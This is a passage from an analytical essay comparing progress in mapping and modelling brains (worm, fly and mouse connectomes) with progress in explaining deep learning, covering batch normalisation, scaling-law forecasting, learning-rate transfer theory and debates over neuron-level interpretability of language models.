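The first complete map, published in 1986, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its makers traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens, and the project took 15 years. The table shows the progress in mapping since then.

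| Year | What researchers mapped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, nervous system | 302 |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 |
| 2025 | Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 |
| 2026 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 |

The count for the male fly comes from WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release from September 2026. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord had appeared in *Nature* in June. The nerve cord does roughly the job of a spinal cord, so these maps show the path of signals much further towards the muscles than the 2024 brain map did.

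Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost 16,500 dollars per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about 100 dollars per neuron. Mammal brains remain much harder to map. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of the animal's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons in that piece. Images of a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

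### Why the worm's map did not produce a working worm

Neuroscientists had a complete map of the roundworm's nervous system by the late 1980s, but the map wasn't enough to explain how the system works. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, was still trying to build a convincing simulation. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the published version doesn't follow chemical trails or learn, as real worms do. Signals in the simulation also travel only from the nervous system to the body, so the nervous system gets no feedback about the body's movements.

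The main problem is that a wiring map leaves out most of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly one responds to another, and sometimes not even whether the signal excites or inhibits it. Researchers had directly measured the electrical behavior of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so OpenWorm's developers had to fill the gaps with values from other species. The 1986 map also combined parts of several worms, whose wiring differs slightly.

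Some signals don't follow the wiring. In a 2023 experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the map suggested, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, one class of these chemicals, and biologists have found 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it activates.

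Recording could in principle supply the missing information, but a crawling worm bends and stretches so much that its neurons are hard for software to track. One of the larger data sets, from 2023, covers about 150 head neurons in roughly 60 moving worms, with fewer than two readings a second.

Newer models do better. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, sends sensory signals back to the simulated nervous system and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Another group pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks that could predict the neurons' activity for up to about 20 seconds. These predictions aren't a conceptual gain, because they don't explain why the neurons behave as they do.

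The worm is evidence against any simple version of Kurzweil's claim, because the map was complete decades before anyone could make much use of it as a model. But many of the obstacles were missing measurements, which better tools could supply, so the worm's history doesn't show that neuroscientists would have failed to understand it with complete data.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from their wiring

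The fruit fly's wiring maps led to results much faster. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections based on the maps. The researchers assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong each kind of synapse is.

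To find those numbers, they trained the model to detect motion in video sequences, using techniques developers use to train AI systems. They gave it no recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions, kept the ten that detected motion best, and compared the simulated neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Some visual neurons respond more when a scene gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Biologists had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median response of the ten models matched it for all 32. The best model matched 30, and guessing would match 16 on average. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion in particular directions and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

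The researchers then removed parts of the method to find out which ones the predictions depended on. Models with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but they did badly on direction of motion. Trained models that included only which types of neuron connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly. Predicting the whole system therefore required both the wiring map and the knowledge that the circuit's function is to detect motion. Biologists already knew this circuit's function, but for much of the brain they don't know what a circuit is for.

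*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) models far more of the brain, with 127,400 neurons, but much more simply. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and the team adjusted only one parameter, the effect of a single synapse.

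They tested the model on the movement a fly makes when it extends its mouthparts to feed. For 106 types of neuron, they predicted whether activating that type would trigger the movement, then activated the same neurons in real flies with light. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of them triggered it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them caused some. The model was correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

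This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do trigger movement, with only one false alarm. The wiring also clearly mattered. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the motor neuron that lifts the mouthparts fired every time. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

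Some of the model's mistakes may come from what it omits. Its neurons have no baseline activity, so inhibiting them does nothing unless something else is activating them. That may be why the model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would have no effect. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, which the team suspected another badly predicted type, Usnea, depends on. When the team blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea cells, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

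Both fly models appeared within weeks of the complete brain map, whereas useful models of the worm took decades. Better methods for fitting models helped, but both teams also chose circuits that biologists had studied for years, partly because they needed known answers to check their models against. The short delay is therefore weak evidence that understanding of brains in general is speeding up. A fairer test would use circuits whose function is unknown. Seung (2024) began such a test in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, using the fly's wiring to predict that six little-studied cell types help it see shapes. Experiments can now check this prediction.

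Brain maps have also made conceptual gains possible. Earlier recordings had found neurons that track which way a fly is facing. The fly also needs to know which way it is travelling, which may be different if it is moving sideways. Urai and colleagues describe how the wiring map revealed a precise offset in the connections between two types of neuron, which led to a circuit model of how the fly converts directions relative to its body into directions relative to the outside world.

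The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that, in the 2026 map of the female fly, neurons controlling a body part receive their strongest input from sensors in that same part. This suggests that local loops produce most actions, with weaker guidance from the brain. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the researchers, calls it "kind of a mystery" how the brain's cognitive regions have so much influence through such weak connections. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake would lead one to expect an answer to raise a new question in this way, though a new question can also be a sign of progress.

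### More data and a chip that engineers understand

Stevenson and Kording also asked how much recording more neurons helps. They tried to predict the spikes of one neuron from the activity of others recorded at the same time, and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, N:

accuracy = a + b × log(N)

Recording 100 neurons instead of 10 adds as much accuracy as recording 1,000 instead of 100. If the number of recorded neurons doubles every 7.4 years, a tenfold increase takes about 25 years, so exponential growth in recording gives only linear growth in accuracy. This resembles Rescher's law of logarithmic returns. The pattern applies when researchers record only a tiny share of the neurons that matter, and accuracy should level off once they record most of them. Older models treated each neuron separately and related its activity to something outside the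 brain, such as the angle of a line on a screen. These models didn't improve with more neurons.

Accuracy of this kind is a narrow measure, and large recordings have also changed how neuroscientists think. In mice doing tasks they had fully learned, much of the activity across the brain reflected movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task. Some variation that looks like random noise in a single neuron is shared by many neurons at once and follows changes in the animal's state, such as how engaged it is. Neuroscientists could not have seen this by recording one neuron at a time. Urai and colleagues write that understanding of how the nervous system controls behaviour "closely trails" the ability to measure groups of neurons.

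Kording has argued since 2011 that better tools would move the bottleneck from collecting data to interpreting it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether neuroscience's methods would work with unlimited data. Jonas and Kording applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and in early game consoles. Engineers know exactly how it works, and hobbyists had photographed a nearly identical chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and written a perfect simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore record everything in the chip while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They used the three games as stand-ins for an animal's behaviours.

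"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games from running. A few transistors were essential to only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need at that moment.

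Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, but had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brains, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for finding which areas influence each other got some links right and missed others. Another, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the results would have led anyone to the basic explanation that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next.

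The results may not apply to brains, which are noisier than chips, work in parallel and may divide their work into regions more clearly. Jonas and Kording agree that people should generalise carefully, but point out that the chip ought to be easier to understand because it has one type of transistor, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. A stronger objection is that they tested standard methods in a simple way, on three games that were only starting up. They suggest that damaging the chip would have revealed more if it had been repeating a single operation. The experiment shows that complete data and popular methods aren't enough together, though it doesn't prove that no method could work. The fly studies had an advantage because Lappalainen and colleagues began with a theory of what their circuit was for.

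### Copying a brain without understanding it

The chip also supports part of the argument that understanding is unnecessary. Its wiring map allowed a perfect simulation, which would have run just as well if nobody had known how the chip worked. In his reply to Allen, Cannon argued that the same holds for brains, provided that scanners can capture what a brain does over time as well as its structure.

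The usual reply is that you have to know which details to copy. This was easy for the chip because people already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, and only the wiring was missing. For the brain, Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of details a central unresolved question. A faithful copy might need only neurons and synapses, or it might also need neuropeptides, particular proteins, direct electrical connections between cells, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Scanning everything would avoid the choice, but no method can do that. Cannon pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging as a sign of progress in capturing brain activity, but it can't distinguish individual neurons.

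Researchers might instead find out which details matter by trial and error, building a model, comparing it with a living animal, adding whatever seems to be missing and trying again. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this in worms, fish and flies first, then using the results to work out how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Allen and Greaves were right that a copy would require knowing how its parts behave, and this approach requires a lot of understanding of neurons. But it might not require knowing how neurons add up to a mind, so Cannon's position holds in a weaker form.

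Two projects from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a copy of a brain is faithful. In March the company Eon Systems attracted attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined Shiu's brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulated body. The program passes signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds.

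The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's behaviour than the video suggests. A handful of its neurons control turning, walking forwards, cleaning and feeding, while a real fly has over 1,000 neurons carrying signals down from the brain. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these controls affects the body. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon Systems calls the visual signals "decorative" because they barely affect what the simulated fly does. The company also says the results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

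Five months later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic movement can prove little about the brain model producing it. They connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They randomly connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

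The artificial network had learned to walk, and the worm's neurons only supplied it with complicated activity to work from. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network would have done just as well. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy whenever a trained program connects the brain to the body. This doesn't undermine the two fly studies of 2024, which tested predictions about particular neurons and checked what happened when the wiring was wrong.

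### What AI has borrowed from brains

AI researchers have borrowed some ideas from the study of brains, as Kurzweil hoped they would. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold, and the units in today's artificial networks descend from it. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons responded to an edge at a particular angle only in one place, while others responded to it across a range of places. Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into an artificial network in 1980, and it became the basis of convolutional networks, including AlexNet.

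A later case is less clear. In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari games partly by storing its past experiences and training on them again in random order. Its researchers called this method biologically inspired because the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, also replays an animal's experiences. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed the method in 1992 as a practical way to learn more from each experience. Neuroscience has also drawn on AI research. In 1997 neuroscientists found that certain neurons that release dopamine behave much like the error signal in a learning rule that AI researchers had already developed with some inspiration from psychology.

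Recent advances owe much less to brain data. The attention mechanism in transformers came from work on machine translation, and the Chinchilla correction came from training hundreds of language models. Developers also experimented on networks to find better training text and ways to train models to reason. None of these advances required a connectome or a recording of a thousand neurons.

The dates also fit poorly with Kurzweil's argument. Hubel and Wiesel recorded one neuron at a time, so AI's most useful borrowing from the brain came before nearly all of the growth in recording. Recordings have improved about 100-fold since 2008, but it is hard to name an important AI method that came from them. AI still depends heavily on the older borrowings, since almost every leading system is made of artificial neurons in layers, but that dependence doesn't show that AI is gaining new ideas from the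 brain. Brains still learn some things from far fewer examples than AI systems need, so AI developers may yet learn something valuable from neuroscience.

At present, neuroscience probably gains more from AI than AI gains from neuroscience. Software based on neural networks traces neurons through the microscope images, and the latest versions have cut some important kinds of error at least tenfold. Lappalainen's team found the unknown numbers in their fly model with standard deep learning methods. Faster progress in mapping and modelling brains is therefore partly due to progress in AI and to the computing power behind it.

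## How well researchers can explain and predict the systems they build

Artificial networks ought to be much easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every parameter, record every step of training and repeat the same experiment. If their understanding is growing, they should be getting better at predicting what a new system will do and at explaining why existing methods work.

### The alchemy dispute

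In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Ben Recht received a "test of time" award at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the two explained that they had used the word to mean a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult. They were worried about a growing gap between how well the field's techniques worked and how well anyone understood them.

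Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, did find it insulting. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He also thought insisting on theory was dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, even though the networks worked, partly because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good answer.

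In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could pass on what they had learned without confusing newcomers.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because LeCun accepted that there was a gap and expected theory to close it. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post by someone who teaches cryptography, adds another precedent by comparing cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. But such gaps can last more than a century. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of such engines in 1824. LeCun's historical examples are a good reason to expect explanations eventually, but they don't show that explanations arrive as quickly as new machines do.

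### An explanation that failed its test

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a training method that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. A network usually trains on small batches of examples. For each batch, the method shifts and rescales the values inside a layer so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The values 2, 4 and 6, for instance, become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then learns how to rescale them further. The method made training faster and more reliable, and it soon became standard.

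Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to later layers stable. Whenever training adjusts the early layers, the later layers receive different inputs and have to adapt again. Ioffe and Szegedy called this problem internal covariate shift.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by making the inputs unstable. They added random noise just after the normalisation and changed the noise's average and spread at every training step. The later layers received less stable inputs than in a network without batch normalisation, yet the network trained almost as well as it did without the noise. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalisation from training.

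They also measured the shift more directly, by checking how much the adjustment calculated for one layer changed after the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalisation often made this change larger.

Santurkar and colleagues argue that batch normalisation helps because it smooths the error. Each training step estimates which way the error slopes and moves the parameters downhill, so only small steps are safe if the slope changes abruptly. With batch normalisation the slope stayed reliable over longer distances, and early in training the difference was close to a hundredfold. To check whether this smoothing mattered more than stable inputs, they tried three other ways of normalising. These made the inputs less stable than in an ordinary network but also smoothed the error, and they helped about as much as batch normalisation.

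More than 6,000 papers had cited batch normalisation by then. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that the first explanation lasted so long partly because nobody had defined internal covariate shift precisely enough to make the explanation easy to refute. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also rejects the explanation, but describes it as no worse than thousands of similarly vague claims that machine-learning researchers publish every year. Anyone counting published explanations would therefore have recorded a conceptual gain in 2015, three years too early.

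### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Researchers can predict some things well without explaining them. To forecast a large model's error, developers train several small models with the same method, fit a scaling law and extend the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP give errors of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78, and that 1.50 of each is unavoidable. The avoidable part is 2.00, 1.60 and 1.28, so it falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. After two more increases it should be about 0.82, so the forecast error at 10²² FLOP is 2.32. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

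That error is an average over a large amount of text, and it is a poor guide to particular abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical average error performed quite differently on tasks. Some forecasters have tried to predict a task score from the average error by rescaling the numbers and fitting a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

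Newer methods do better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without using the average error. If developers keep the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law. This is consistent with the work of Lourie and colleagues, who wanted to know when such laws work, since a fixed ratio may be one of the conditions.

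The most accurate recent predictions come from a neural network rather than a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained on the past scores of public models to predict their later scores. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that weren't in its training data.

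This is progress in prediction, and it counts as understanding under Dellsén's definition. But it isn't a conceptual gain, because researchers have replaced a formula they couldn't explain with a network they can't explain either. A low average error can hide large errors on individual tasks, since scores on some tasks level off or fall as models grow. None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has written a test for.

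### Carrying settings from small to large models

In one important case, theory came first and gave developers something they could use. Before training a network, developers must choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. If the rate is too low, training wastes compute, and if it is too high, training can fail. The best rate normally changes with the network's width, which is the number of units in each layer. Trying twenty rates on the largest model would be too expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it.

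Theorists have studied what happens when a network becomes infinitely wide. The starting values of its parameters have to shrink as width grows, or the numbers passing through the network grow without limit. Whether the network learns new internal representations of its data depends on how fast the output layer's starting values shrink. If they shrink with the square root of the width (10 times smaller when the network is 100 times wider), each parameter in a very wide network hardly changes during training, and the network learns no new representations. If they shrink in proportion to the width (100 times smaller in the same case), the other parameters have to change more to compensate, and the network does learn new representations.

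Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this analysis to the learning rate in 2021. The rates have the form

learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ

where η₀ is a number that developers find by experiment and c comes from the theory. Yang and Hu found that every choice of exponents which neither stops training nor makes it explode leads to one of the two outcomes above. Only one set of exponents lets the whole network keep learning representations. With those exponents, the best η₀ should stay nearly the same as the network gets wider, and in 2022 experiments on transformers confirmed this. Developers can now tune a small model and transfer the settings.

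The theory still doesn't fully explain why the transfer works. It describes networks of infinite width, but in practice the transfer works only if the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths. Simon and colleagues cite recent studies that begin to explain why they do. Even so, the theorists derived a rule from an account of how networks learn, and it then held in new experiments. The Chinchilla correction, which is at least as useful, came from experiments.

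### What theories of deep learning predict

Simon and colleagues think results like this are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict broad quantities, such as a network's error or how its parameters change during training. They don't expect it to explain every parameter, just as a theory of gases doesn't describe each molecule.

Researchers can exactly predict some aspects of how simplified networks learn. If they remove a network's nonlinear parts, so that its output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, they can solve the equations of training under certain starting conditions. The solution shows that the network learns stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Real networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, though nobody has derived this for them in general.

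Another prediction concerns how sharply the error curves around the network's current parameters. Take the simplest case, a bowl in which the error is ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so a training step with learning rate η moves the network from x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ) × x

If the curvature λ is greater than 2 ÷ η, where η is the learning rate, each step takes the network past the bottom to a point further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. If the curvature is 250 and the bottom is at 0, a network that starts at 1 moves to −1.5, then to 2.25, and keeps moving further away.

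By this reasoning, training should fail once the curvature passes the limit. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in real networks the curvature typically rises to 2 ÷ η and then hovers there while the error keeps falling. A year later, other researchers explained that the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter regions, which brings the curvature back down. By 2025 researchers could use this account to predict the path of training closely in realistic networks, but only when every step uses all the training data. Developers of large models use batches of the data instead, and the theory is incomplete for that kind of training. It also doesn't explain why the curvature rises to begin with, except in simplified networks.

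What researchers still can't predict or explain matters more. Nobody can reliably work out a scaling law's exponent from the data and the network's design. Researchers have proposed several explanations of why error follows a power law at all, but they don't agree on which is right. It is also unclear why Adam, the optimiser that developers have relied on for a decade, beats simpler ones when training language models. Simon and colleagues list ten such questions and expect answers within a decade. Although they argue that a theory is on its way, they write, more than eight years after Rahimi's speech, that training large models "remains more alchemy than science".

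### Features, circuits and a neuron that adds "John"

A theory of training wouldn't explain how a particular network answers a particular question. To find that out, interpretability researchers look for features, the things a network represents internally, and circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a step of a computation.

Features are hard to find because a neuron (a single unit in a network) often responds to several things. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features on the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the first one's activity into features that came closer to representing one thing each, and studied those instead of studying neurons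 directly.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of how the older view could mislead. One neuron in a Llama model from Meta becomes active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is John. Judged by what activates it, the neuron looks like a jumble, and an automated description based on those activations doesn't mention "John".

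Shone and Dunlap looked at what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output, and they switched neurons off to test their conclusions. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

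### From 1.7% to 90% of neurons

This work followed *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, and he now argues that the field misread that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, he found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. He also retrained the old image network with newer design improvements but the same size and data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

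For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, the figure was about 1.7%. The models, tools and definition of "one job" all changed between the two estimates, so the difference doesn't measure growth in understanding. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on where one sets the thresholds. If he is right, then as with internal covariate shift, researchers accepted superposition as a plausible explanation and built methods around it for years before anyone tested it properly.

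His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) followed with measurements of a newer Qwen mixture-of-experts model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the experts for each piece of text, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with values guessed from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it.

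Each figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Telling relevant passages from random text may need only a rough idea of the topic. A 2.9% rise in error can also correspond to a large cut in training. If half the error is unavoidable, 2.9% of the total is 5.8% of the part that training can reduce. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach's team measured for a modern transformer, cutting training compute by about 45% would raise error by that much. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability products. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or working with it.

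A check on more models gave a mixed result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many for each token, and a researcher who wants to explain one step of its output has that many more active parts to consider.

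### What a description of every neuron would leave out

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside.

The 90% and 0.01% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting neurons whose function someone can name. Explaining an answer also requires knowing how thousands of those functions combine, and that step can be large. In Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor, standard methods didn't reveal how the chip works, even with a perfect record of every transistor. Errors also accumulate. If explaining one answer took twenty descriptions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be only about 36%.

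*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey of the field, divides the unsolved problems into three groups. Researchers need to improve their methods and concepts, work out how to apply them to particular goals, and deal with social and political questions about how people will use the results.

Some researchers have responded by lowering their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. They would instead work directly on problems that matter for making AI safe and judge their progress by experiment. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should still aim for full understanding, because practical methods that nobody understands will eventually break.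 It accepts that "full understanding" has no exact definition, but says researchers can still measure progress towards it and are far from reaching it.

DeepMind's change of direction is some evidence that progress toward full explanation was slow in 2025, but not strong evidence, because a team can also drop a productive line of research for one it thinks more urgent. Within a year, the work on neurons had made full explanation look more realistic again.

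### Counting delays and surprises

Understanding would be easier to track if researchers recorded how long it takes to find a tested explanation for each method. Published papers already contain the information needed. The table uses dates mostly from Simon and colleagues, and includes some regularities that researchers observed as well as methods they invented.

| Method or regularity | First reported | Tested explanation | Delay |
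|---|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser | 2014 | none by April 2026 | over 11 years |
| Batch normalisation | 2015 | 2018 | 3 years |
| Power-law fall in error with scale | 2017 | none by April 2026 | over 8 years |
| Clustering of a classifier's final representations | 2020 | 2021 | 1 year |
| Curvature hovering at 2 ÷ η | 2021 | 2022, in part | 1 year |

The shorter recent delays don't show that explanation has sped up. Anything that first appeared in 2021 and was explained by 2026 has a delay of at most five years, whereas older cases had time for longer ones. The three completed delays average under two years, but that average leaves out Adam and scaling laws, the two entries that matter most to companies training large models. Both recent successes are regularities that theorists chose because they looked simple. Five cases are also far too few to establish a trend, and most come from a paper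 arguing that a theory is coming.

A fairer measure would be the share of methods with at least, say, 1,000 citations that had a tested explanation within three years. Researchers could then compare methods from 2012 to 2015 with those from 2020 to 2023, giving each the same amount of time. Batch normalisation suggests a reasonable rule for deciding what counts as a tested explanation. The explanation should make a prediction that could have failed, and a group other than the inventors should have checked it.

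A second measure is the share of surprising abilities and failures that somebody predicted. Before each major model, researchers would write down what they expected and why, and judges would later compare these predictions with what happened. Grace's surveys provide a rough version of this for capabilities, and the experts' predictions were far off. TasteVal similarly tested predictions of the results of small experiments. Neither collected the reasons behind the predictions, so a forecaster who extended a trend would score as well as one who understood the system.

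### Explanation against capability

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Explanations have improved since then, especially of what individual neurons do. But they have probably fallen further behind the models' capabilities, because developers keep training larger models and adopting new methods without waiting for explanations of the old ones. The Gemma results suggest that larger models have more parts to explain, even though each part is easier to describe. Simon and colleagues think the mysteries are arguably deeper now than they were ten or twenty years ago.

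This judgement rests on scattered evidence, since nobody has applied one measure of explanation to each year's best models, and it could change quickly. Tigges's team had AI agents do work that used to take a person many hours for each neuron, so researchers can now describe more neurons by using more compute. That would make explanation another activity that speeds up as AI becomes more capable. The descriptions will amount to understanding the whole model only if researchers can use them to predict its behaviour in untested situations.
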